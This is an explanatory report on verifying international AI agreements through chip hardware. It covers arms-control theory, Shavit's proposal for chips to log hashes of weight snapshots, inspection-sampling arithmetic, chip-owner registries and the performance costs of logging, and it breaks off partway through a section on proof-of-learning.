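# Hardware-enabled verification of AI agreements: weight snapshots, attestation and the security-transparency trade-off

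## Why checking an agreement on AI puts secrets at risk

Hardware-enabled verification uses AI chips, or devices attached to them, to produce evidence about the work the chips do. It would let a data centre operator show a regulator or a rival state that it is following a rule on AI without handing over its models. These rules apply to the largest projects. For example, a law or treaty might cap the computation used to train a model, or require safety tests before a developer offers a model to the public.

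Rules on AI training are hard to check because a permitted training run and a forbidden one look alike from outside. To train a large model, a developer runs the same kind of arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips for months to adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Suppose a treaty banned training on data about dangerous pathogens. A satellite can photograph the data centre and a meter can record its power use, but a lawful medical model and a banned one could be trained on the same chips in the same building. To tell them apart, an inspector seems to need the code, the data and the weights. These are among the most valuable things an AI developer owns, and an inspector who copied the weights would have a copy of the model.

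Demand for a way around this problem has grown quickly. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) put the first day's count at 1,134 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the count had passed 1,200 a day later. The letter, most of which is reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support work with other countries on the technical means and institutions for controlling the speed of automated AI development. IFP, a Washington think tank, responded by recommending that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In September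 the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei had already argued in June for binding regulation modelled on aviation safety. Somebody has to check that the labs keep to the limits, whether a government imposes them or the labs agree on them.

### The trade-off in arms control

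States have faced the same difficulty with older weapons. Arming is expensive, and two rivals who both held back could keep the same balance of power for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why they seldom do. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can always let its rival inspect its territory. But inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. The security-transparency trade-off is the conflict between revealing enough to prove compliance and revealing so much that the state's security suffers.

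Their model has two states. B can arm, and A can watch. In each round A offers B a share of whatever they dispute, and B then decides whether to spend an amount k on secret arming, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ. This probability is low when A relies on its own spies and satellites, and higher when B admits inspectors. B keeps its word only if

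δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the deal saves the two sides, and so the most A can offer B as a reward. G is what B would gain from new weapons, compared with what it would get if A caught and punished it, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. The left-hand side is the reward B stands to lose, either because the new weapons become obvious or because A catches the attempt. The condition therefore sets a minimum for τ, which is higher if a state can build the weapon faster or if the weapon shifts the balance of power further.

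There is also a ceiling on how much inspection B will accept, because what A learns improves its prospects in a war or an arms race. Past a certain point, A does better by exploiting that knowledge than by honouring the deal, and B, expecting this, keeps the inspectors out. A deal that depends on inspection is possible only if the ceiling is at least as high as the floor. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection gives A no advantage at all, some deal is always possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat, and detection never has to be certain.

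Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. This is a real concern for AI because much lawful computing resembles unlawful computing.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq is one of three arms races on which Coe and Vaynman test the theory. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own survival. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him, and he lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. He had reason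 to be afraid, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials read the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the hulls and the naval treaties of Washington and London needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have told which they were making. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them at home to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British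 guarantee against German attack, and would have learned from inspections how poorly equipped Britain was to honour it.

The third test, the Cold War, includes a case in which a device changed the outcome. A 1951 CIA estimate had already noted that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s the two superpowers negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough for satellites to miss. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then found that it could not accept the same terms for its own facilities. Coe and Vaynman describe how the negotiators resolved this in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical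 first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory exit that measured the second stage through the closed canister and revealed little else. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987. Soviet officials still watched the device closely, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the terms allowed.

The sensor was only part of the reason the Soviet leadership judged inspection less risky. The leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so they would probably have judged the risk lower even without the sensor. The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in very costly rivalries, but the spending figure does not measure how many other agreements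 failed because of it.

### Why AI looks like a hard case

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the variation by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones, and it determines how closely an inspector must look. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much else the inspector will see. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and compared them with the record of negotiations.

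Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is narrow in use. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors need close access, but they learn little about tanks or aircraft from touring the plant. States accepted these intrusive inspections. Warships are widely used but easy to recognize, so states could limit them by watching from a distance. Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is used everywhere and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". They place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in this zone. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons are hard to verify because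 a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to determine a spacecraft's purpose could expose sensitive information to an unacceptable degree.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because any sign of a military purpose would lie deep in the code, and states would refuse to show algorithms that also run in other weapons and commercial products. They suggest that governments regulate states' use of AI instead of its possession, but admit that a response would then come only after the damage.

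That forecast deserves weight, but Vaynman and Volpe hold monitoring capabilities constant to isolate the effect of technology, so their theory does not address an instrument that detects more while disclosing less. The two pairs of scholars also disagree about how much instruments have mattered. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites for the SALT I agreement of 1972, which limited missile launchers after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and for missiles; by the 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger. The satellites and the clearer distinction between missiles and space rockets probably both helped. A similar distinction would be difficult to create for AI, since developers have strong reasons to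 use the same general-purpose chips for everything, so better instruments are the more promising route.

### What hardware would have to change

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an instrument for AI must reduce how much secret information a verifier gains at any given chance of detection. The inspected state can then accept more monitoring, while the minimum the verifier needs stays the same. The X-ray sensor did this for one missile factory. Coe and Vaynman also mention using a third party that inspects everything and reports only whether a state complied, but they note that both sides have to trust it and that the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq is a reason not to. A chip or monitoring device that reveals only a verdict would play the same role and have the same weakness, because each side would have to be convinced that the other had not tampered with it.

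*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for the parties to such a check. The prover operates AI chips and wants to show that it follows the rules. The verifier checks the prover, and may be a regulator, a rival state or an international body.

Most proposals build on a few standard security tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. A prover can therefore hand over the hash of a training record, or of the copies of the weights that a chip saves during training, without revealing the contents, and cannot replace the record later without detection. A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message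 and that nobody has altered it since.

The signing key belongs to the chip's root of trust, the small part that the chip's other security claims depend on. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software, so a prover cannot swap in a version that keeps false records. An attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, about its identity, firmware (the low-level software that controls it) and configuration. A verifier far from the data centre can use the attestation to judge whether to believe what the chip reports.

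None of these tools removes the trade-off on its own. A verifier who holds only a hash can tell that the prover has committed to some record, but not whether the record describes a lawful training run. A person or a machine must eventually examine the record, and that examination must leak very little. The signature and the attestation can be trusted only if the key stays secret and the chip's maker is honest. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on the chips themselves.

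### How reliable the checks must be

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a treaty on AI does not need near-certain detection. If it did, these weaknesses might be fatal. The paper considers a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those who favour racing assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but use it to argue against racing. The prospect of such an advantage would give a nuclear-armed rival a reason to attack before the project was finished. The system could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it, and would give whoever did control it enormous power at home. On this view, even the winner does badly, and each state prefers mutual restraint as long as it believes that the other will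 hold back too.

Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with numbers, which give one state the following payoffs:

| | The other side complies | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 10 | 0 |
| Racing | 2 | 1 |

These values follow the written description in their paper. The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races, contrary to the text. If p is the probability that the other side complies, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above 1/9. A state that thought its rival only 20 per cent likely to comply would still do better to hold back. The checks would only have to keep each side's confidence in the other's compliance above this low threshold.

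The exact fraction means little, since Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers for illustration. The important number is the 2, the payoff from breaking a deal that the other side keeps. If that payoff is T, the threshold is 1/(11 − T), which is one half when T is 9 and complete certainty when T is 10. Above 10 there is no threshold, because a state does better by racing whether its rival complies or cheats. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies that name to the competition among AI companies. Confidence that the other side will comply does not stop a state from racing in this case. A check must expose cheating early enough for the cheat to lose more than it gains, which brings back the floor in Coe and Vaynman's model.

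Which game governments are playing depends on how dangerous they think it is to win. A government confident that it could control a superintelligent system, and that no rival would dare to attack first, might well put T above 10. Katzke and Futerman describe a more cautious government, which sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds the system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it cares only about survival, it will build the system, but checks that brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse that decision. The case for imperfect verification is therefore good only if leaders on both sides believe the technology is fairly dangerous, and verification hardware cannot create that belief.

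Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about detection. They concede that control of AI in general would probably fail for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. But they argue that a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that satellites could find them without any inspection, unless developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far less computation. Baker and colleagues stress, however, that locating a data centre is far from knowing what runs inside it. Commercial developers already train on a very large scale, so any treaty that lets them continue needs a way to check what their data centres are running.

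### Four things a verifier must establish

Baker and colleagues break the task into four subgoals. Their scheme starts from declarations: each organisation with a large number of AI chips reports which chips it has and what it does with them. A declared workload is a computation that the prover has reported in this way, in full or as a hash. The verifier then has to establish that:

1. Declared work is reported truly. A prover might describe the training of a harmless model when its chips in fact trained another.
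2. Declared work is compliant. A prover might report a run honestly and hope that nobody notices the prohibited biological sequences in the data.
3. Known chips do nothing undeclared. A prover might report half of what a data centre does and use the remaining time for a secret project.
4. No chips are hidden. A prover might build a data centre that it never reports, or scatter the chips over many small sites.

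If all four subgoals are met, the only large-scale violation still possible is one that a prover assembles from small violations of several kinds. A cheating prover will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier caught nine false reports in ten but found only four hidden data centres in ten, the system would in effect catch a cheating prover only four times in ten.

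The scheme covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. It misses smaller jobs, which limits the rules it can support. A verifier might confirm that 90 per cent of a model's training data met some standard, but not that all of it did, because a small run could go unseen. Even a model verified to have used fewer FLOP than the limit may be dangerous, and as chips and algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. No fixed limit on computation is likely to work indefinitely, so Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while others prepare defences.

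Some of the four subgoals put secrets at more risk than others. To check what a declared workload was, a verifier needs evidence derived from weights, data and code, the material a competitor would most like to steal. A list of chips and data centres is less sensitive. An adversary could use it to choose targets for an attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

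## Weight snapshots logged by the chip, as proposed in 2023

To find out what a declared workload really was, a verifier needs evidence the prover could not have made up afterwards. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips collect this evidence while they work. At random moments, each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and log a hash of that copy. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of the chips, and the prover would have to account for every hash they found.

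A verifier could use this evidence to check compliance with a treaty, which might limit the total compute of a training run, ban certain training data, restrict reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or cap a finished model's scores on tests of dangerous skills. Shavit wants the system to withstand government hackers. He assumes that the prover will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant, so a high risk of detection should deter it.

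### From interrupt to inspection

A large model has too many weights for the memory of one chip, so developers split them over many. Each chip holds a weight shard of millions or billions of numbers and updates it after every training step. The shard is thus always a fresh product of the run, and its exact values depend on the data and settings that came before. Shavit's procedure captures it as follows:

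1. At every clock cycle there is a tiny chance that the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes it. The timing has to be random, because a prover who knew when the next snapshot was due could load a harmless model just beforehand. The verifier sees nothing at this point.
2. The chip sends its weight shard to the host, the ordinary processor that controls it, and the host saves the copy in the prover's own long-term storage. The verifier does not receive the copy.
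3. The firmware computes a hash of the same memory. It can store the hash on the chip, in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to. The verifier then learns nothing until an inspection, which suits a data centre with no connection to the outside world. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash with its secret key, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. In that case the verifier knows when each chip took a snapshot, but not what was in it.
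4. From time to time the prover reports the hashes its chips have logged. With each one it supplies hashes of the matching training transcript, the record of the run's settings, ordered data and intermediate weights. The verifier can now see which chips the prover assigns to which run, though still not the contents.
5. The verifier draws chips at random from a register of owners and inspects them. An inspector compares the serial number with the register, reads the hashes on the chip and looks for signs of tampering. Provers who do not want inspectors in their data centres can send the chips to a neutral site, after removing storage drives and other sensitive parts.
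6. The prover loads the original shard and the transcript into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides guard. Software there tests whether the transcript would have produced the shard and whether the run kept the rules. The verifier sees only the results.

The hash matches only the exact shard that was logged, so the prover must later produce that shard or fail the check, even though the verifier never held a copy. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors of company accounts do. The matching transcript is harder to protect against forgery, because a prover might try to invent a lawful history for weights from a forbidden run.

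The procedure also depends on the chip running firmware that logs snapshots. Secure boot would block versions the manufacturer hasn't signed, but the manufacturer would have to sign only those that log snapshots. Nvidia once used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Manufacturers have already signed many versions that log nothing, so the chip must also block a return to older versions. A prover might still run the old firmware for months and update it just before an inspection. To prevent this, Shavit would have the chip attest at an earlier date that it had installed the update. An attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat all these protections but usually damages the chip, which is why the scheme includes physical inspections.

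### How many chips to inspect

A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors do not need to see every chip. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above H FLOP. If each chip performs *a* FLOP per day, a prover who wants to finish such a run in T days needs at least H/(aT) chips. An inspector who picks a chip at random from the prover's stock of C chips therefore has at least an H/(aTC) chance of picking one that took part.

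That chip must also have logged a snapshot. Snapshots come at random, on average f times a day, so the chance that a chip takes at least one in a monitoring period of Tm days is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). Multiplying the two chances gives the probability that one inspection turns up evidence. If the verifier makes s inspections in every monitoring period and wants to catch the run with probability p, then

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

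The table applies the formula to one of Shavit's examples and to a run and a chip stock that are each about a hundred times larger. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Symbol | Meaning | Shavit's example | Larger example |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | size of the run to catch | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| C | chips in the stock | 100,000 H100s | 10 million H100-equivalents |
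| a | FLOP per chip per day | 8.64 × 10^19 | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | length of the run | 30 days | 30 days |
| Tm | monitoring period | 30 days | 30 days |
| f | snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| p | chance of catching the run | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s | inspections per monitoring period | about 62 | about 62 |
| | inspections per year | about 760 | about 750 |

In Shavit's example, the run needs at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the stock. About 95 per cent of them log a snapshot within the month, so each inspection has a 3.6 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from the run. The formula gives about 760 inspections a year, although the paper's table lists 771.

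The larger example is closer to the industry of 2026. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the training of OpenAI's GPT-5, about one-fifteenth of the 10^27 FLOP in this example. The larger example requires nearly the same number of inspections as the smaller one, because the number depends on the size of the run relative to the computing power of the whole stock. Smaller runs in the same stock are much harder to catch. To find a run the size of GPT-5 among the same 10 million chips, inspectors would have to examine about 11,600 chips a year.

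A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run, where H is the limit, does not prove a violation, since the prover might have stopped at the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, in which any snapshot from the second half proves a violation. A verifier who wants to catch runs that only just exceed the limit can use H/2 in place of H in the formula, but this requires about twice as many inspections. With a still lower threshold and rolling inspections, the verifier could detect a forbidden run before it reached the limit.

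A prover might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is then less likely to include one of those chips, but the run also goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent even if the run takes a hundred times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the total chip-time stays the same. The chips take just as many snapshots, and more chips hold evidence. Shavit also assumes every chip works at its theoretical maximum. Real chips are slower, so a real run would need more of them and would be easier to find.

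Several provers could instead each contribute a few chips to a joint run, so an inspector who audited only one of them would be looking for a very small share of its chips. This matters most in agreements between states, since a government could order many firms to take part. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as one stock. He estimates that if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

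The number of inspectors needed will rise as computing power grows. Shavit's imagined stock equals 30 million H100-equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives Google around 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million early in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace the stock would pass 50 million by the end of 2026, and the same limit would require about 390 inspectors. That is still a small organisation for a treaty of this importance, but a fixed limit takes more inspectors to check every year, unlike a limit that rises with the largest runs.

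### Registers of chip owners

Random sampling fails if the prover has chips that the verifier does not know about. Shavit therefore adds a directory of who owns each AI chip. Monitors at the factories would start it by counting the chips produced. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, which efficient AI training needs. The finished wafers then go to a larger number of companies that cut and package them, so each company would have to document every handover, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. When a chip reached its buyer, the directory would link its identity number to that owner, who would have to report any later sale or loss.

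The inspections also check the directory, because a prover who has secretly sold a chip cannot produce it when an inspector asks for it by serial number. A prover might instead claim that a fire destroyed thousands of chips, so Shavit proposes that the verifier investigate any such large loss.

Later proposals extend the idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a group of allied states could start a registry that tracks each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare registry entries with factory logs, customs papers and large buyers' purchase records in regular and surprise audits.

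Tracking would work far better for new chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that the supply chain for new chips is narrow enough to watch. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production as a last resort. Nothing comparable exists for chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies and assigned another 1.1 million to China as a whole, leaving 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents.

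A registry entry also does little to help a verifier if the owner has lied about where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At full speed, 10,000 H100s perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, which is more than the 10^25 FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

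Epoch AI's public figures are the closest thing to a worldwide chip registry, and they are based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China and lists the owners of a significant minority of the world's computing power as "Other". A government that could compel sellers and buyers to report would have better data. It would also need to know who uses each chip, because model developers often rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of that hardware. An inspector who selected one of these chips would find it in a cloud company's data centre and would have to ask OpenAI for the training transcript.

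### What the snapshots cost in speed

The chips in a training run work in step, so when one freezes to take a snapshot, the others may have to wait. Shavit acknowledges this delay but does not estimate it. If an H100 copies all 80 GB of its memory to the host at 64 GB per second, each snapshot takes roughly 1.25 seconds. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a run on 10,000 chips would stop 1,000 times a day and lose about 1.4 per cent of its time. A run on 100,000 chips would stop 10,000 times and lose about 14 per cent.

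Shavit expects provers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent, and the largest runs would come close to 20 per cent or exceed it. Epoch AI lists a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s as the largest in September 2024, and one with the power of 300,000 by June 2025. A run on 300,000 H100s would lose more than a third of its time to snapshots. Newer chips would make little difference. Nvidia's GB200 has 192 GB of memory per chip in Rahman's list of hardware, so a copy at the same speed takes 3 seconds, but each chip does about 2.3 times as much work as an H100, so a run needs fewer of them.

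The simplest remedy is to take fewer snapshots. If each chip took one every hundred days on average instead of every ten, the loss on 100,000 chips would fall from 14 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Fewer chips would hold evidence at any time, so the number of inspections in the larger example would rise from about 750 a year to about 2,800. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require two more inspectors, whose salaries provers would willingly pay to recover an eighth of a giant data centre's output.

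The firmware could also make each pause shorter. It could copy only the weights, leaving out the other data that a chip's memory holds during training, such as the gradients that determine the next update. Shavit notes that the firmware can compute the hash with little overhead if it uses the chip's own processing power. Since the weights don't change between updates, the chip might even compute the hash immediately and copy the weights while it continues to work. Engineers would have to test whether this would give the prover a chance to interfere.

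The chips could also all take their snapshots at the same time. One pause of 1.25 seconds every ten days would add almost no overhead, however many chips took part. Shavit suggests that a server trusted by the verifier could send the signal. But the signal would have to pass through the prover's network, and the prover could delay it long enough to swap the weights. Shavit leaves this problem open. Taking snapshots less often avoids it and would probably keep the overhead low.

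### What the chip can miss

The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, but every training program arranges its memory differently. Shavit offers two solutions. In the first, the chip logs the location that the prover claims for the weights, along with a copy of the program it is running, and the verifier checks the claim later. In the second, the chip runs only programs that a trusted server has examined and signed, much as an iPhone runs only software that Apple has approved. The second is more intrusive because the prover must submit its code before it can start work. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed locating the weights as an open research problem, since a prover may disguise its code and the location of its model. If a prover can hide the weights from the firmware, the chip logs hashes of irrelevant data and the sampling formula no longer applies.

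Scientists also use AI chips for other heavy computing, such as climate models, which have no neural network to copy. A prover could pass off a training run as one of these. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers in cooperative settings have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Shavit suggests that chips could save occasional copies of their memory and code whatever they are running, so that the verifier could later identify the training runs. He accepts that some chips must be exempt from logging until such methods are reliable, which limits the guarantee to the chips that the prover has agreed to have monitored.

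If even 5 per cent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents went unmonitored, those chips could perform 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 30 days at full speed, more than twice the larger run in the table. Shavit would also like to spare schools and small research groups the burden of compliance, and suggests limiting the connections between their chips so that the chips could not be used together to train a large model. He does not say how an inspector would later verify how the chips had been connected.

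Older chips create the same gap for a different reason. When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that trustworthy logging needs. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Shavit mentions permanently attaching a chip to a host processor that has the missing features. Rapid growth reduces the share of older chips. If the total stock triples in a year, chips from before that year make up only a third of it by the end. But an agreement that slowed chip production would also slow this turnover, so governments could not wait for the old chips to disappear.

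Developers might try to evade the rules by spreading training over many small sites. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, modelled this method using the DiLoCo family of algorithms. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then compress and average their changes, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough. He limited each site to the computing power of 16 H100s, the level above which one treaty proposal would require registration. In his simulation, 34 such sites with hardware worth about $31 million could carry out the equivalent of a 10^25 FLOP run within about two years. This is an extrapolation, since the largest published run using this kind of method took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but Rahman made most of his assumptions unfavourable to the evader.

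Scattering training across many sites would defeat a verifier who looks for large buildings, but not Shavit's scheme, which samples chips wherever they are. It is also inefficient. In Rahman's 10^25 FLOP case the efficiency is 37 per cent, so the chips must do about 2.7 times as much work as in a single cluster, and they would log about 2.7 times as many snapshots. For this reason, Rahman counts chip tracking among the most effective countermeasures. Scattered training becomes dangerous when a rule exempts small sites, because a developer could then divide a large project into exempt pieces. A verifier should therefore be much more willing to exempt particular uses that it can check than to exempt every owner below a certain size.

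Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because much of the computation in this kind of training is inference, the running of a model to produce output. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Shavit points out that firmware can take snapshots during inference too. But a snapshot only establishes which weights were in memory, and an inspector cannot tell from it whether the answers went to customers or back into training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so a developer of that size would have plenty of room to report research as inference. Snapshots from many chips might still expose the deception, because a model that serves the public usually keeps the same weights for some time, whereas the weights of a model in training keep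 changing.

Reinforcement learning also weakens one of Shavit's safeguards against invented transcripts. He proposes that developers log a hash of their training data before a run starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own data during training, so the developer has no complete dataset to hash at the start. Shavit notes that it is not obvious how to extend the safeguard to such cases.

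The scheme protects the model from the verifier, but the stored copies could attract thieves. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, 100,000 H100s would produce 10,000 copies a day, totalling up to 800 terabytes. One shard is of little use to a thief, but the weights change slowly towards the end of many runs, so someone who stole enough late shards might assemble a close approximation of the finished model. The prover can encrypt the copies, as long as it can recover the original data when the verifier asks for it. Taking snapshots less often also reduces the amount of data at risk. The transcripts are probably a more attractive target than the snapshots, because they include complete checkpoints of the model, which the prover must keep until the verifier has finished.

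### Feasibility and the lack of a prototype

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rated the feasibility of many verification methods. They rated weight logging by chips as medium and expected it to take one to five years to design and deploy. A medium rating means that the method needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They rated a registry of chip owners and locations as high and expected it to take less than a year, because the world already knows how to build one.

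Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic, including that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of their estimates. The range of one to five years is best read as the time a crash programme might need. Other estimates for security features built into chips are longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop the features, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

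No one appears to have published a working prototype of Shavit's logging firmware by late 2026. In April 2026, Ansari placed the whole approach, including both snapshots and transcripts, in the category "requires R&D", which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Newer designs still include the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), for example, lists detailed logs with weight snapshots as one form of evidence that a separate security processor could supply, alongside methods that would disclose only whether the chips had followed the rules. Experiments on real hardware have turned to other kinds of evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, taken with sensors outside it.

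A first trial of snapshots could use existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think logging on these chips is probably worth attempting, even though they are less secure. Shavit urges companies to rehearse physical inspections with governments and nonprofit groups. A cooperative developer could run the logging software on a few thousand chips and measure how much it slowed the training run. A second team could then try to hide the weights from the software.

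## Proving which training run produced a snapshot

After an inspector reads a hash off a chip and the prover produces the matching weight shard, the verifier knows only that those numbers were in the chip's memory at some moment. Most rules on training concern what data the model learned from, how long the training lasted, or what the rest of the model looked like, so the training transcript has to supply these facts. The transcript includes the training settings, among them the random seed that fixes every random choice, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's weights from different points in the run.

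A verifier can use a shard to confirm a transcript because hardly any other training history would produce that shard. Even with every number rounded to a single bit, a shard of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values, and a given set of data and settings leads to almost exactly one of them. Shavit rejects the most direct check, repeating the whole run to see whether the shard appears, because the verifier would need as much computing power as all the developers it checks. Repeating the run would also not prove that the transcript is genuine, since a prover might have invented a second transcript that ends in the same shard. In the crudest version, the prover claims that the snapshot shows the random numbers from which training starts, before any training has happened.

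### Re-running parts of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had already worked out a cheaper check for a different purpose. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to show who had trained it, and a developer who farms out training to be able to catch workers who return false results. Training proceeds in steps, each of which updates the weights using a small batch of data. The check works as follows:

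1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also records which data went into each step, with a hash of those data, and the settings in force.
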